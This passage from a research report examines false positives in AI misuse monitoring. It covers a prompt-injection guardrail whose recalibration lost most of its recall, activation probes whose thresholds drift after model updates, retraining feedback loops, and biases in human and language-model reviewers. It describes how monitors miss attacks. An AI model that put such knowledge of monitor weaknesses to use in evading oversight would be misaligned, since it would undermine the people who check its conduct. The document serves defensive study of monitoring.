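Xiao then collected another 192 harmless replies from each model. The broad tasks were still acknowledging an email, quoting it, paraphrasing it or reusing it as a template, but the requests had new wording and the source emails had a new format. The guardrail now flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). Because he changed the wording and the format together, the test cannot separate their effects. In an earlier run, where the calibration and test requests shared templates, the calibrated thresholds produced no false positives on the test replies.

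Calibration also eliminated most of the guardrail's recall. In the main test, 19 of Luna's replies to malicious emails passed on an instruction that two later agents followed. The guardrail caught 11 of these replies at its default threshold but only one at the calibrated threshold.

The underlying problem is that a harmless reply may share more text with an email than a reworded attack does. At the default threshold, the guardrail flagged every harmless reply that correctly quoted or reused the whole email as requested. The AUROC for separating Luna's successful attack replies from its harmless ones was only 0.64. A higher threshold can reduce such a detector's false positives, but only by missing most of the attacks.

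Half of the harmless replies in Xiao's test came from tasks that called for heavy copying, so the rates do not apply to ordinary email. The 192 test replies came from only 24 request templates, so they are weaker evidence than 192 independent replies would be.

### AI-text detectors on old web pages

Detectors of AI-written text have a different target, but their users set thresholds in the same way. Their false positives are unusually easy to identify, because people wrote nearly all the text on the web before 2022. A flag on a page from before then is almost certainly wrong, and nobody has to judge the writer's intent.

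In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked the detectors they used to study more than five million web pages. They set the threshold of one detector, the open version of Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written text in benchmarks, then ran it on pages from 30 snapshots of the web taken between 2019 and 2021. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language.

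A few of these pages may have contained text from early language models. To check, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. This supports treating the open detector's flags as errors, and it also shows that a detector can produce few false positives on web pages.

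The false positives also clustered within websites. Visokay and colleagues take this as a sign that the open detector was reacting to site templates rather than the writing.

### A jump at deployment or growth over time

A classifier set for a 1% false-positive rate might flag 5% of harmless traffic on its first day and stay at 5%. Another might start at 1% and rise by one percentage point every quarter. Both would flag 5% after a year, but the first needs one recalibration, while the second needs regular recalibration. A model update may cause a further jump in either case.

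Most of these tests can detect only the jump between one kind of traffic and another. Tehabsim and colleagues compared curated prompts with real ones, and Xiao compared two sets of invented tasks, so neither followed the same traffic over time. The four workloads in the SpecGuard test show what could happen if users changed what they asked for, but not whether or how fast they do. The old web pages span three years, but the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues used assumes that each detector's false-positive rate on a given type of page was constant until 2022. The 28.5% figure is therefore an average over the period and cannot show a trend.

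To measure growth in false positives, researchers need to apply the same detector and threshold to harmless items from several dates. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, did this with 7,462 applications, each containing five essays, to an American master's program in public policy. They used the commercial detector GPTZero and counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it that way with high confidence.

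The applications covered six admissions cycles, from 2020 to 2025. ChatGPT came out one day before the deadline for the 2022 cycle, so few if any applicants in the first three cycles could have used it. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays in any of those cycles, so its false-positive rate stayed close to zero. The rate was this low even though the researchers counted applicants with at least one flagged essay, which gave the detector five chances to wrongly flag each person. They also found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

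This is good evidence that false positives need not increase over time, but the conditions were favorable. The essays belonged to one genre, and the program kept most of its questions the same. The threshold for a flag was also strict enough to leave a wide margin, so human writing could have moved somewhat closer to it without being flagged. The test ends when ChatGPT arrives, because flags on later essays may be correct. If people have since begun to write more like chatbots, the detector may now make more mistakes, and this method could not detect them.

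*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for chatbot traffic. Thresholds set on early weeks of WildChat flagged 12% of later ordinary weeks, against a nominal rate of 1%. These percentages count whole weeks of traffic, not messages, and a single figure for all the later weeks cannot show whether the rate kept rising.

A detector's overall false-positive rate can also rise because the mix of harmless traffic changes, even if its error rate on each type of item stays the same. In the web study, bilingual pages rose from 38% to 41% of all pages containing English between January 2019 and August 2026. If the open Pangram detector kept flagging 4.5% of human-written English-only pages and 28.5% of human-written bilingual ones, this shift would add a roughly estimated increase of less than one percentage point to its overall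 false-positive rate. The increase from the benchmark to real web pages was much larger.

The mix of tasks that people give to an AI agent could change faster. At its default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged none of Luna's 48 harmless acknowledgments but 37 of its 48 harmless quotations. If an email service handled only these two tasks, and quotations rose from 5% to 20% of its replies, the guardrail's false-positive rate would rise from about 4% to 15%, even though the guardrail and its threshold hadn't changed.

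## Tests in which the model or the classifier is updated

In most of the tests so far, the classifier stayed the same while the traffic changed. But developers also retrain the classifier and replace the model it monitors. Either change can alter the false-positive rate even when the harmless prompts stay the same.

### How a model update can move every score

The risk is most direct for activation probes. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe like the one in the jailbreak tests, multiplies each number by a weight learned from labeled prompts and adds the results to get a score.

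Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes for detecting cyber misuse performed about as well as language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes on Gemini, its main AI model.

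A probe is trained on a particular model's activations. If a developer trains that model further, the same prompt produces different activations, so the unchanged probe gives the prompt a different score. A classifier that reads only the prompt's text would still give it the same score.

Suppose a probe flags any prompt that scores 5 or more, and four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4 while three harmful ones score 6, 7 and 8. If an update adds 2 to every score, the harmless prompts score 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the probe flags half of them instead of none. AUROC stays at 1 because every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one. A developer who checks only AUROC after an update therefore can't tell whether the false positive rate has risen or fallen.

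### What happened in 18 cases

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 public updates of open models. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the older model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same probe and threshold on the newer model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases in two phases of nine.

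In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase came when Mistral-7B, a base model trained only to predict text, was replaced by the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other case had a larger AUROC change in either direction.

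The table shows seven of the 18 cases. Shire and Kim averaged each ratio over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the ratio for Mistral-7B differs a little from 15.12 ÷ 1.01.

| Update | Phase | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-trained | 1 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-trained | 1 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
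| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-trained | 1 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction training | 2 | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, next training step | 2 | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

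Recall rose in all ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled. The update had in effect lowered the threshold, so the probe flagged more harmful and harmless prompts alike. For the Mistral-7B probe, the gain in recall did not make up for the extra false positives. A flag multiplied the odds that a prompt was harmful by about 39 before the update, but only by about 5 afterwards. In the one case where the false-positive rate fell sharply, the updated probe missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts, so a developer who looked only at complaints about wrong flags would have mistaken the update for an improvement.

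False positives rose especially sharply on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim also used XSTest, a test set with 250 such prompts. The Mistral-7B probe at a middle layer went from flagging 5% of these prompts to flagging 48%.

The two phases do not establish that updates to a base model do more damage than updates to a finished chatbot, because the phases also differed in other ways. Shire and Kim gave every model the bare prompt in the first phase, but gave instruction-trained models their usual chat format in the second. The phases also used different sets of prompts, and only the second-phase updates were chosen by a rule fixed before the results existed. In both second-phase cases where the rate doubled, the input format changed along with the model. When Shire and Kim read the activations from the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's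 message, the rate did not double in any second-phase case, though this check also changed the layer they used.

Shire and Kim describe a concurrent, anonymous study that used a single design to test probes on successive checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The probes' rankings held up, but the false-positive rate drifted from its 5% target. The rate drifted less when the developer updated a model that had already had some training after the base stage. This fits the pattern in the two phases and would make the first instruction training riskier for a probe than later releases.

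The type of training data also mattered. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B on general instructions and another on examples meant to make it safer. After 25 training steps, the probe's false-positive rate was off target by an average factor of about 1.6 across layers for the general version and about 10 for the safety version. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side that the probe treats as harmful. More training did not increase the errors. Each version comes from a single training run.

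All of this applies only if a developer keeps the same probe and threshold when the model changes. Shire and Kim don't claim that any company does this, and they tested only open models with up to nine billion parameters.

### Why a small shift has a large effect

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes by the mean and spread of the scores of harmless inputs. An update may move the mean toward the threshold, widen the spread, or do both.

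If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above it, and the probe flags about 3.4% of harmless prompts. If the spread also grows by 20%, the distance falls to 1.83 ÷ 1.2, or 1.52 of the new standard deviations, and the rate rises to about 6.4%. The wider spread alone would raise the rate to only 2.6%. With an unchanged spread, the mean would have to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations to produce the 15% rate found for Mistral-7B.

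The same shift has a larger relative effect on a stricter threshold. A shift of half a standard deviation raises a 5% false-positive rate about two and a half times, to 12.6%, and a 0.1% rate nearly five times, to 0.48%. Similarly, in Shire and Kim's data, the Mistral-7B update multiplied the false-positive rate by 17 at a 1% target and by five at a 5% target. A developer who sets a very strict threshold to protect ordinary users will therefore see a larger relative increase in false positives from a small upward shift in scores.

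To test the explanation, the researchers shifted and rescaled the scores from before each update to match the new mean and spread, then counted how many crossed the threshold. They predicted in advance that this would work in the second phase. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in about 90%. This figure overstates the method's accuracy because many of the rates had barely moved. Among the 22 that had clearly moved, the method succeeded in 77%, compared with 41% when the scores were shifted but not rescaled. The method uses scores from after the update, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

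### Re-setting the threshold

If the update preserves the probe's ranking of prompts, a developer can keep the probe and change only the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine first-phase cases, the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. This required no new labels because the stored prompts were already known to be harmless.

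Re-setting the threshold does not always restore the old recall. In the Mistral-7B case, recall was 40% before the update; after it, recall was 79% with the old threshold and 35% with the new one. In most other cases, recall ended up close to its original level or above it. The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor. In the concurrent study, re-setting worked only with harmless prompts from the population used to validate the original threshold. A developer who stores curated prompts would repeat the error that Tehabsim and colleagues found with Dolly.

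Much of the other research on updated models measures ranking, so it cannot show whether false positives grew. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two open models after fine-tuning and after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 in AUROC, a ranking measure, as large. Quantization caused such drops in 1% to 3% of tests, and fine-tuning in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most.

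By that standard, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes was out of date. They placed each probe at the layer where it had worked best, whereas Duan averaged over six layers. They did not establish why their results differ from Duan's. The difference matters in practice because a new threshold cannot fix a worse ranking. Even with the false-positive rate held at 1%, the median recall of Duan's harmfulness probes fell by ten percentage points.

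Duan repaired the ranking in all 111 tests that needed it by mapping the new model's activations back into the old model's activation space. Shire and Kim tried two such mappings on their first-phase cases. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one mapping and in six with the other.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides another example of stable ranking with more false positives. When Tsatsos moved probes to distilled models, which developers train to imitate another model's answers, AUROC changed by about 0.01 at most. According to Shire and Kim, however, the probes flagged more harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and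 Louizos, 2026) describes probes designed to move between models. These lost less performance after updates than standard probes, though the transfer sometimes failed.

### Longer inputs on the same model

A new model may also accept longer inputs, so users' prompts change along with the activations. Kramár and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed and tested the effect of long prompts alone. They set the thresholds using short prompts, then attached whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), to harmless coding requests.

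| Classifier | False positives, short coding prompts | False positives, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores | 1.1% | 82% | 0% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% |

If a probe averages its scores over a million tokens, a short harmful request barely changes the average, and the probe misses it. Using the highest score instead makes false positives more likely in longer text, because each extra token is another chance for one, just as each extra exchange is in a long session. Averaging the scores over ten tokens at a time before taking the highest reduces the effect of isolated high scores, and Kramár and colleagues chose that probe for further work. Another probe, trained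 directly on long prompts, worked about as well but cost 22 times as much to train.

The chosen probe did worse on harmless prompts about cybersecurity, flagging 6.7% of short requests and 11.5% of longer conversations. This is partly because of how the researchers set the threshold. They gave a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, but gave a false positive on a harmless cybersecurity request less than half the weight of a missed attack. These test results do not show how often the deployed probes flag Gemini's users.

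### Retraining the classifier itself

A developer who retrains a classifier also changes its scores, even if the monitored model stays the same. A threshold of 0.8 may flag one harmless item in a thousand in one release and one in a hundred in the next. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes keeping the meaning of the scores constant. At each release, the developer runs harmless items through the new classifier and converts its raw scores to a standard scale, on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 a rate of 0.1%. Customers can then keep the same thresholds across releases.

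Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, tested the conversion on credit card payments. He fitted it on about 60,000 legitimate payments and checked it on another 139,000. The 1% setting flagged 1.02% of them, and the 0.1% setting flagged 0.1005%. The 0.01% setting flagged 0.0093%, but that is only 13 payments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%.

The test used one classifier and one dataset from one period, so it shows that the conversion is accurate but not that it stays accurate across real releases. Berlin also assumes that harmless traffic stays fairly stable while attacks change quickly, but a general chatbot's harmless traffic may change quickly too.

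### Learning from its own flags

Calibration cannot correct mistakes in the training data, and retraining a classifier on its own flags can introduce them. Reviewers normally label the items that the classifier flags. Those labels are convenient for retraining, but they leave out the traffic that the classifier did not flag.

Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that name, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge releases him, so the records contain no outcomes for defendants kept in jail. With a misuse classifier, the missing outcomes are instead for the cases it didn't flag. Reviewers discover many of its false positives, but nobody looks at the misuse it missed.

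If the developer fills that gap by treating all unflagged traffic as harmless, the classifier's misses become training data. In the first example, the classifier missed 190 of 1,000 harmful requests on the starting day, and all 190 would be labeled harmless. The next version would flag similar requests less often. It would probably produce fewer false positives but also catch less misuse. Because the developer can't see the misses, they might mistake this for an improvement.

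The loop can raise false positives if reviewers wrongly uphold some flags. The retrained classifier then learns that a harmless request was harmful and flags others like it. Suppose the classifier stops flagging the requests that reviewers clear, while each wrongly upheld flag leads the next version to flag six similar harmless requests. The number of false positives after each retraining is then

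current false positives × share wrongly upheld × 6

Starting from 1,000 false positives a day, the outcome depends on how careful the reviewers are.

| Retraining | Reviewers wrongly uphold 20% | Reviewers wrongly uphold 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First | 1,200 | 600 |
| Second | 1,440 | 360 |
| Third | 1,728 | 216 |
| Fourth | 2,074 | 130 |

If reviewers wrongly uphold 20% of false positives, each false positive leads to 1.2 new ones, and the number doubles in four rounds. If they wrongly uphold 10%, each leads to 0.6, and the errors eventually disappear. These numbers are invented, and real growth would slow as the classifier ran out of similar requests to flag. But whether errors increase still depends on whether each one produces more than one new error. If the developer skips review and uses the flags as labels, all false positives are upheld, and the records will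 show none of them as errors.

A feedback loop can also form when past detections determine where reviewers look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) examines systems that use crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record crime where they patrol, so the system sends more officers there, and they record still more. The paper proves that, in a mathematical model of such a system, police can keep returning to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

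Review teams could fall into the same pattern. Suppose 1.2% of biology sessions and 1% of chemistry sessions are harmful, and a developer divides 1,000 weekly reviews between the two in proportion to the misuse found in each the week before. If the reviews start evenly split, reviewers find six cases in biology and five in chemistry, so biology gets 545 reviews the next week. The ratio of biology to chemistry reviews then grows by a fifth each week. Biology gets 86% of the reviews after ten weeks and 97% after 20, though its misuse rate is only slightly higher.

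The total number of false positives doesn't have to rise in this case. But if reviewers make some mistakes, most of the wrong labels will be about biologists, and retraining will concentrate false positives among biologists. Chemistry gets so few labels that the classifier may flag less and miss more there.

In Ensign and colleagues' model, crimes reported by the public weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it unless someone also changes the data fed into the system. Outside reports of misuse would play a similar role for an AI developer. Reviews of randomly chosen sessions would help more, because the classifier's earlier flags don't affect which sessions reviewers see.

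## Experiments on reviewers when targets become rare

Retraining can multiply false positives or remove them, depending on how often reviewers wrongly uphold a flag. Psychologists have tested whether people make this mistake more often when targets become rare, and have found two opposite effects. In some experiments, people widen the category and report items they would earlier have passed over. In others, they become more reluctant to report a target and miss more of the real ones.

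### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the widening effect in seven studies. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and judged each as blue or not blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share started at 50% and fell in steps after dot 200, reaching 6% from dot 351 onward. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

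The first group judged the same colors in almost the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group came to call more of the dots blue, mainly those in the middle of the range, where the color was ambiguous.

| Study | Items | People analyzed | Trials | Share of targets | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | 21 | 1,000 | 50% → 6% | 12.5 |
| 2 | Dots, with a warning | 39 | 1,000 | 50% → 6% | 21.7 |
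| 3 | Dots, no instruction | 91 in all of Study 3 | 800 | 50% → 6% | 22.0 |
| 3 | Dots, told to be consistent | | 800 | 50% → 6% | 27.8 |
| 3 | Dots, told to be consistent and offered money | | 800 | 50% → 6% | 15.3 |
| 4 | Dots, gradual fall | 37 in all of Study 4 | 800 | 50% → 6% | 15.9 |
| 4 | Dots, sudden fall | | 800 | 50% → 6% | 15.3 |
| 5 | Dots, rising share | 22 | 1,000 | 6% → 50% | −8.1 |
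| 6 | Faces | 48 | 800 | 50% → 6% | 4.8 |
| 7 | Research proposals | 84 | 240 | 33% → 4% | 5.1 |

The coefficients come from regression models of the log odds that a person calls an item a target. They measure how much more the link between an item and the answer changed over the session than in a group whose share of targets stayed constant. Positive values indicate a wider category and negative values a narrower one. The coefficients cannot be converted directly into a percentage of extra dots called targets, or compared across dots, faces and proposals.

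Warnings and instructions did little to reduce the effect. In Study 2, students knew in advance that blue dots would become less common, but they still widened the category. In Study 3, Levari and colleagues asked some students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. They gave others the same instruction and also offered $10 to the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect. With the money added, the coefficient was about 30% lower than with no instruction, but the effect was still clear. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive.

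The effect also appeared with more complex categories. In Study 6, students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless.

Study 7 is the closest to misuse review, because the students read short texts and had no time limit. They acted as an ethics board that approved or rejected proposals for experiments. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using scores from a separate group of online raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

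Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start calling healthy tissue a tumor because tumors have become rare. A written misuse policy, like the definition of a tumor, is meant to stay the same when cases become rare. If reviewers widen it without noticing, they uphold flags that they would have cleared under the same policy a few months earlier.

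### Why people also miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found the opposite in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In one of their experiments, people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, they missed a considerably larger share of the weapons. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that many experiments have replicated the effect and that it also occurs in expert radiologists and airport security screeners.

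Signal detection theory describes both effects as shifts in one quantity, the reviewer's criterion. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how harmful each flagged session is, on a numerical scale. Impressions of harmless sessions follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of harmful sessions follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer upholds a flag if the impression exceeds the criterion, which works like a classifier's threshold.

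| Criterion | Harmless sessions upheld | Harmful sessions upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (liberal) | 31% | 93% |
| 1.0 (midway) | 16% | 84% |
| 1.5 (conservative) | 7% | 69% |

The distance between the two curves, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful sessions from harmless ones, and it is 2 in every row of the table. Prevalence-induced concept change is a move toward the liberal end, and the low-prevalence effect is mainly a move toward the conservative end.

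A reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by becoming more conservative as harmful sessions become rarer. If half of the sessions are harmful, a criterion of 1.0 minimizes errors. If only 10% are, the best criterion is about 2.1. The reviewer then upholds only 2% of harmless sessions and 46% of harmful ones, and makes mistakes on 7% of all sessions, compared with 16% at a criterion of 1.0. Lowering the criterion to 0.5 would raise the error rate to 28%. But this calculation treats missing a harmful session as no worse than upholding a harmless one. If misses are worse, the best criterion is lower, as Elkan's formula for classifiers also implies.

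### Feedback can reverse the effect

Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to whether people got feedback on their answers. They repeated the dot task online and analyzed the results of 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. In both versions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of 600 trials.

When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colors apart (d′) stayed about the same, so the change was mostly in their criterion for calling a dot blue. This happened whether people did the version with feedback first or second.

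Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different information with and without feedback. Without feedback, they know only how often they have answered yes. If that rate drops, they may think they have become too strict about what counts as a target and try to correct for it. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. In the example above, a reviewer with a criterion of 1.0 makes equal numbers of false alarms and misses when half of the sessions are harmful, but nine false alarms for every miss when 10% are. The obvious correction in the second case is to say yes less often.

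In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. The result was the same, except that people who did the version with feedback first did not widen the category in the later version without it. They seemed to keep the stricter criterion they had just learned. If this effect lasts, reviewers who train on cases with known answers may be less prone to concept change, but the experiment was too short to show whether it does.

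People who received feedback also missed some unmistakable targets once targets had become rare. A moderate shift in the criterion does not explain those misses. They also answered faster, so haste may cause part of the low-prevalence effect.

Feedback does not explain every result. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became more conservative with feedback when matches were rare, but did not shift in either direction without it. The dot and shape experiments also did not test delayed or partial feedback, the only kind most reviewers could get.

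### Other explanations and the limits of the evidence

One alternative to Lyu and colleagues' explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by both its position between the extremes they have seen and its rank among the other items. For example, if dots are spread evenly from purple to blue, a dot 45% of the way to blue is also bluer than 45% of the others. If only 6% of the dots now come from the blue half, its position is unchanged, but it is bluer than about 85% of the dots. If position and rank count equally, its score rises from 45% to 65%, so a person who says "blue" above 50% would now call it blue.

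*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a test of this account that Levari published in 2022. When he extended the range at the rare end, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. For misuse review, this suggests that the most blatant cases influence reviewers' judgments more than their number implies. If a developer bans the most obvious offenders first, this removes the top of the range, and borderline requests may then look worse by comparison.

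Each judgment may also depend partly on the items and answers just before it. This would happen even when prevalence is constant, and a fall in prevalence would only change what usually comes before a borderline item. If so, both the order and the contents of a review queue could affect judgments.

The original studies analyzed 342 Harvard students, with average ages of about 18 to 23 across the studies. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* examines the same question in an older group. Lyu and colleagues report a preregistered replication, with the plan fixed before data collection, but Levari was one of the researchers. Others have independently found related effects. Albrecht and Spektor cite work in which adults and children shifted the boundaries between emotions when the mix of expressions changed and feedback stopped.

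The results for body size are less consistent. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect occurs in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, and they suggest that social expectations determine where it appears. According to its title, however, the study of men that they cite found that a change in the prevalence of muscular bodies biased young men's judgments, while a change in the prevalence of thin bodies did not. The effect may therefore depend on which feature people care about, so it may not be equally strong for malware, biology and harassment.

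None of these experiments tested content moderators or security analysts. In Lyu and colleagues' results, professionals such as radiologists, screeners and fingerprint examiners mostly show the low-prevalence effect.

### What happens in a queue of flagged sessions

A misuse reviewer sees only what the classifier has flagged, so the share of harmful sessions in the queue is the classifier's precision. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, misuse fell to a tenth of its previous level. A reviewer of random sessions would hardly have noticed, but the share of harmful sessions in the queue fell from 47% to 8%, which is close to the change in the dot experiments.

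Anything else that changes precision, such as a new threshold, could therefore shift reviewers' standards too. Study 5, in which blue dots became more common, suggests the process also works in reverse. If a better classifier or a surge in misuse raises precision, reviewers may begin to clear borderline cases they used to uphold.

The next table applies the three criteria to the flags in that example. The size of the shifts is invented.

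| Situation | Harmless flags upheld | Harmful flags cleared | True precision | Precision in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall, criterion 1.0 | 159 | 143 | 47% | 48% |
| After, criterion unchanged | 159 | 14 | 8% | 22% |
| After, liberal criterion (0.5) | 309 | 6 | 8% | 36% |
| After, conservative criterion (1.5) | 67 | 28 | 8% | 12% |

Even if reviewers keep the same criterion, their records make the classifier look better than it is, because they now wrongly uphold more flags on harmless sessions than there are real cases. If they widen the category, they uphold nearly twice as many harmless flags, and recorded precision falls only from 48% to 36%, so a manager would not see how drastic the real decline was. If they become more conservative, the records are more accurate, but reviewers miss twice as many harmful sessions as they would with an unchanged criterion.

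If the developer retrains on these labels, the shift in the reviewers' judgment also affects the classifier. In the earlier model of retraining, each wrongly upheld flag led to six new false positives. Each false positive would then produce about 1.9 new ones under the liberal criterion, so the errors would grow. It would produce 0.95 under the unchanged criterion and 0.4 under the conservative one, so the errors would decline. In this invented case, a shift of half a standard deviation in the reviewers' judgment determines whether the classifier gets better or worse.

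Two features of real reviewers' work make concept change more likely. Reviewers rarely learn what a user intended, so their situation resembles the version without feedback, in which people widened the category. They also see many ambiguous items, because a harmless session enters the queue only if it looked harmful to the classifier.

Other pressures work against this effect. The feedback reviewers get is likely to be one-sided, since a wrongly banned user may appeal but a successful attacker will not report the miss. Appeals would therefore show reviewers mainly their false alarms and could make them more conservative. Axelsson expected security officers who receive mostly false alarms to become distrustful, and such distrust could also make reviewers more conservative. A reviewer who has dismissed thirty flags in a row may read the next one less carefully.

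Misuse review also differs from the experiments in ways that could weaken either effect. The students saw hundreds of dots in one session and had no definition of blue to consult, whereas a reviewer may read long transcripts over several months, with a written policy and colleagues to consult. Together, the experiments make it plausible that reviewers widen their standards when precision falls and feedback is scarce, but we can't use them to estimate how much this would happen in a real review team.

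### Language models as reviewers

Developers increasingly use language models to review flagged text. No published experiment appears to have gradually made harmful items rarer in a language model's queue and compared its verdicts on the same borderline items before and after. Evidence on whether these models show prevalence-induced concept change is therefore indirect.

If the developer gives the model each item in a new conversation, the model has no memory of earlier items, so a change in their mix cannot affect its verdict. The model can still inherit a shift in reviewers' judgment if the developer trains it on their recent labels or includes their decisions as examples in its instructions. If many items share a conversation, the model can compare them with one another, so a change in the mix could affect its verdicts.

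Developers can save money by combining items, because they avoid paying to process the same instructions each time. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this practice on 2,000 social-media comments, which five small open models rated for harm in batches of 25. Reshuffling the comments into new batches changed between 13% and 16% of the decisions. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed only 4% to 7%.

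Some models also flagged fewer comments when they rated them in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it rated them singly and 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%. Their AUROC rose slightly, so an accuracy check that re-set the threshold would have missed the drop in flags. Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more in batches, and GLM-4 flagged the same share. Xie and Alanwar did not vary the share of harmful comments, so their test shows that rating comments together affects the verdicts, but not whether rarity does.

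Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, came closer by controlling the earlier verdicts. He gave 12 models a series of items whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed, then a test item, and compared the result with the verdict on that item alone. Across code review, content moderation and ratings of meals, the most common verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. For content moderation it changed in about 11%, and the average shift was not clearly different from zero once he allowed for having only 21 test comments. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items the model was already unsure about as on others. Five earlier items had about as much influence as fifty, whereas people in the dot experiments had hundreds of trials over which their concept could change.

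The direction of such effects varies between tasks. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which language models rated documents as less relevant to a search when they came after highly relevant ones. A misuse reviewer with the same tendency would judge borderline requests more harshly when blatant ones became rare, as people did with the dots.

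*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found the reverse in a task about purchases. The models it tested were more likely to treat a purchase as one made for pleasure after seeing more examples of that kind. By analogy, seeing fewer examples of misuse would make a model less likely to call something misuse. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most language models that judge safety keep most of their verdicts when they receive new context, though that context was extra information rather than a series of other cases.

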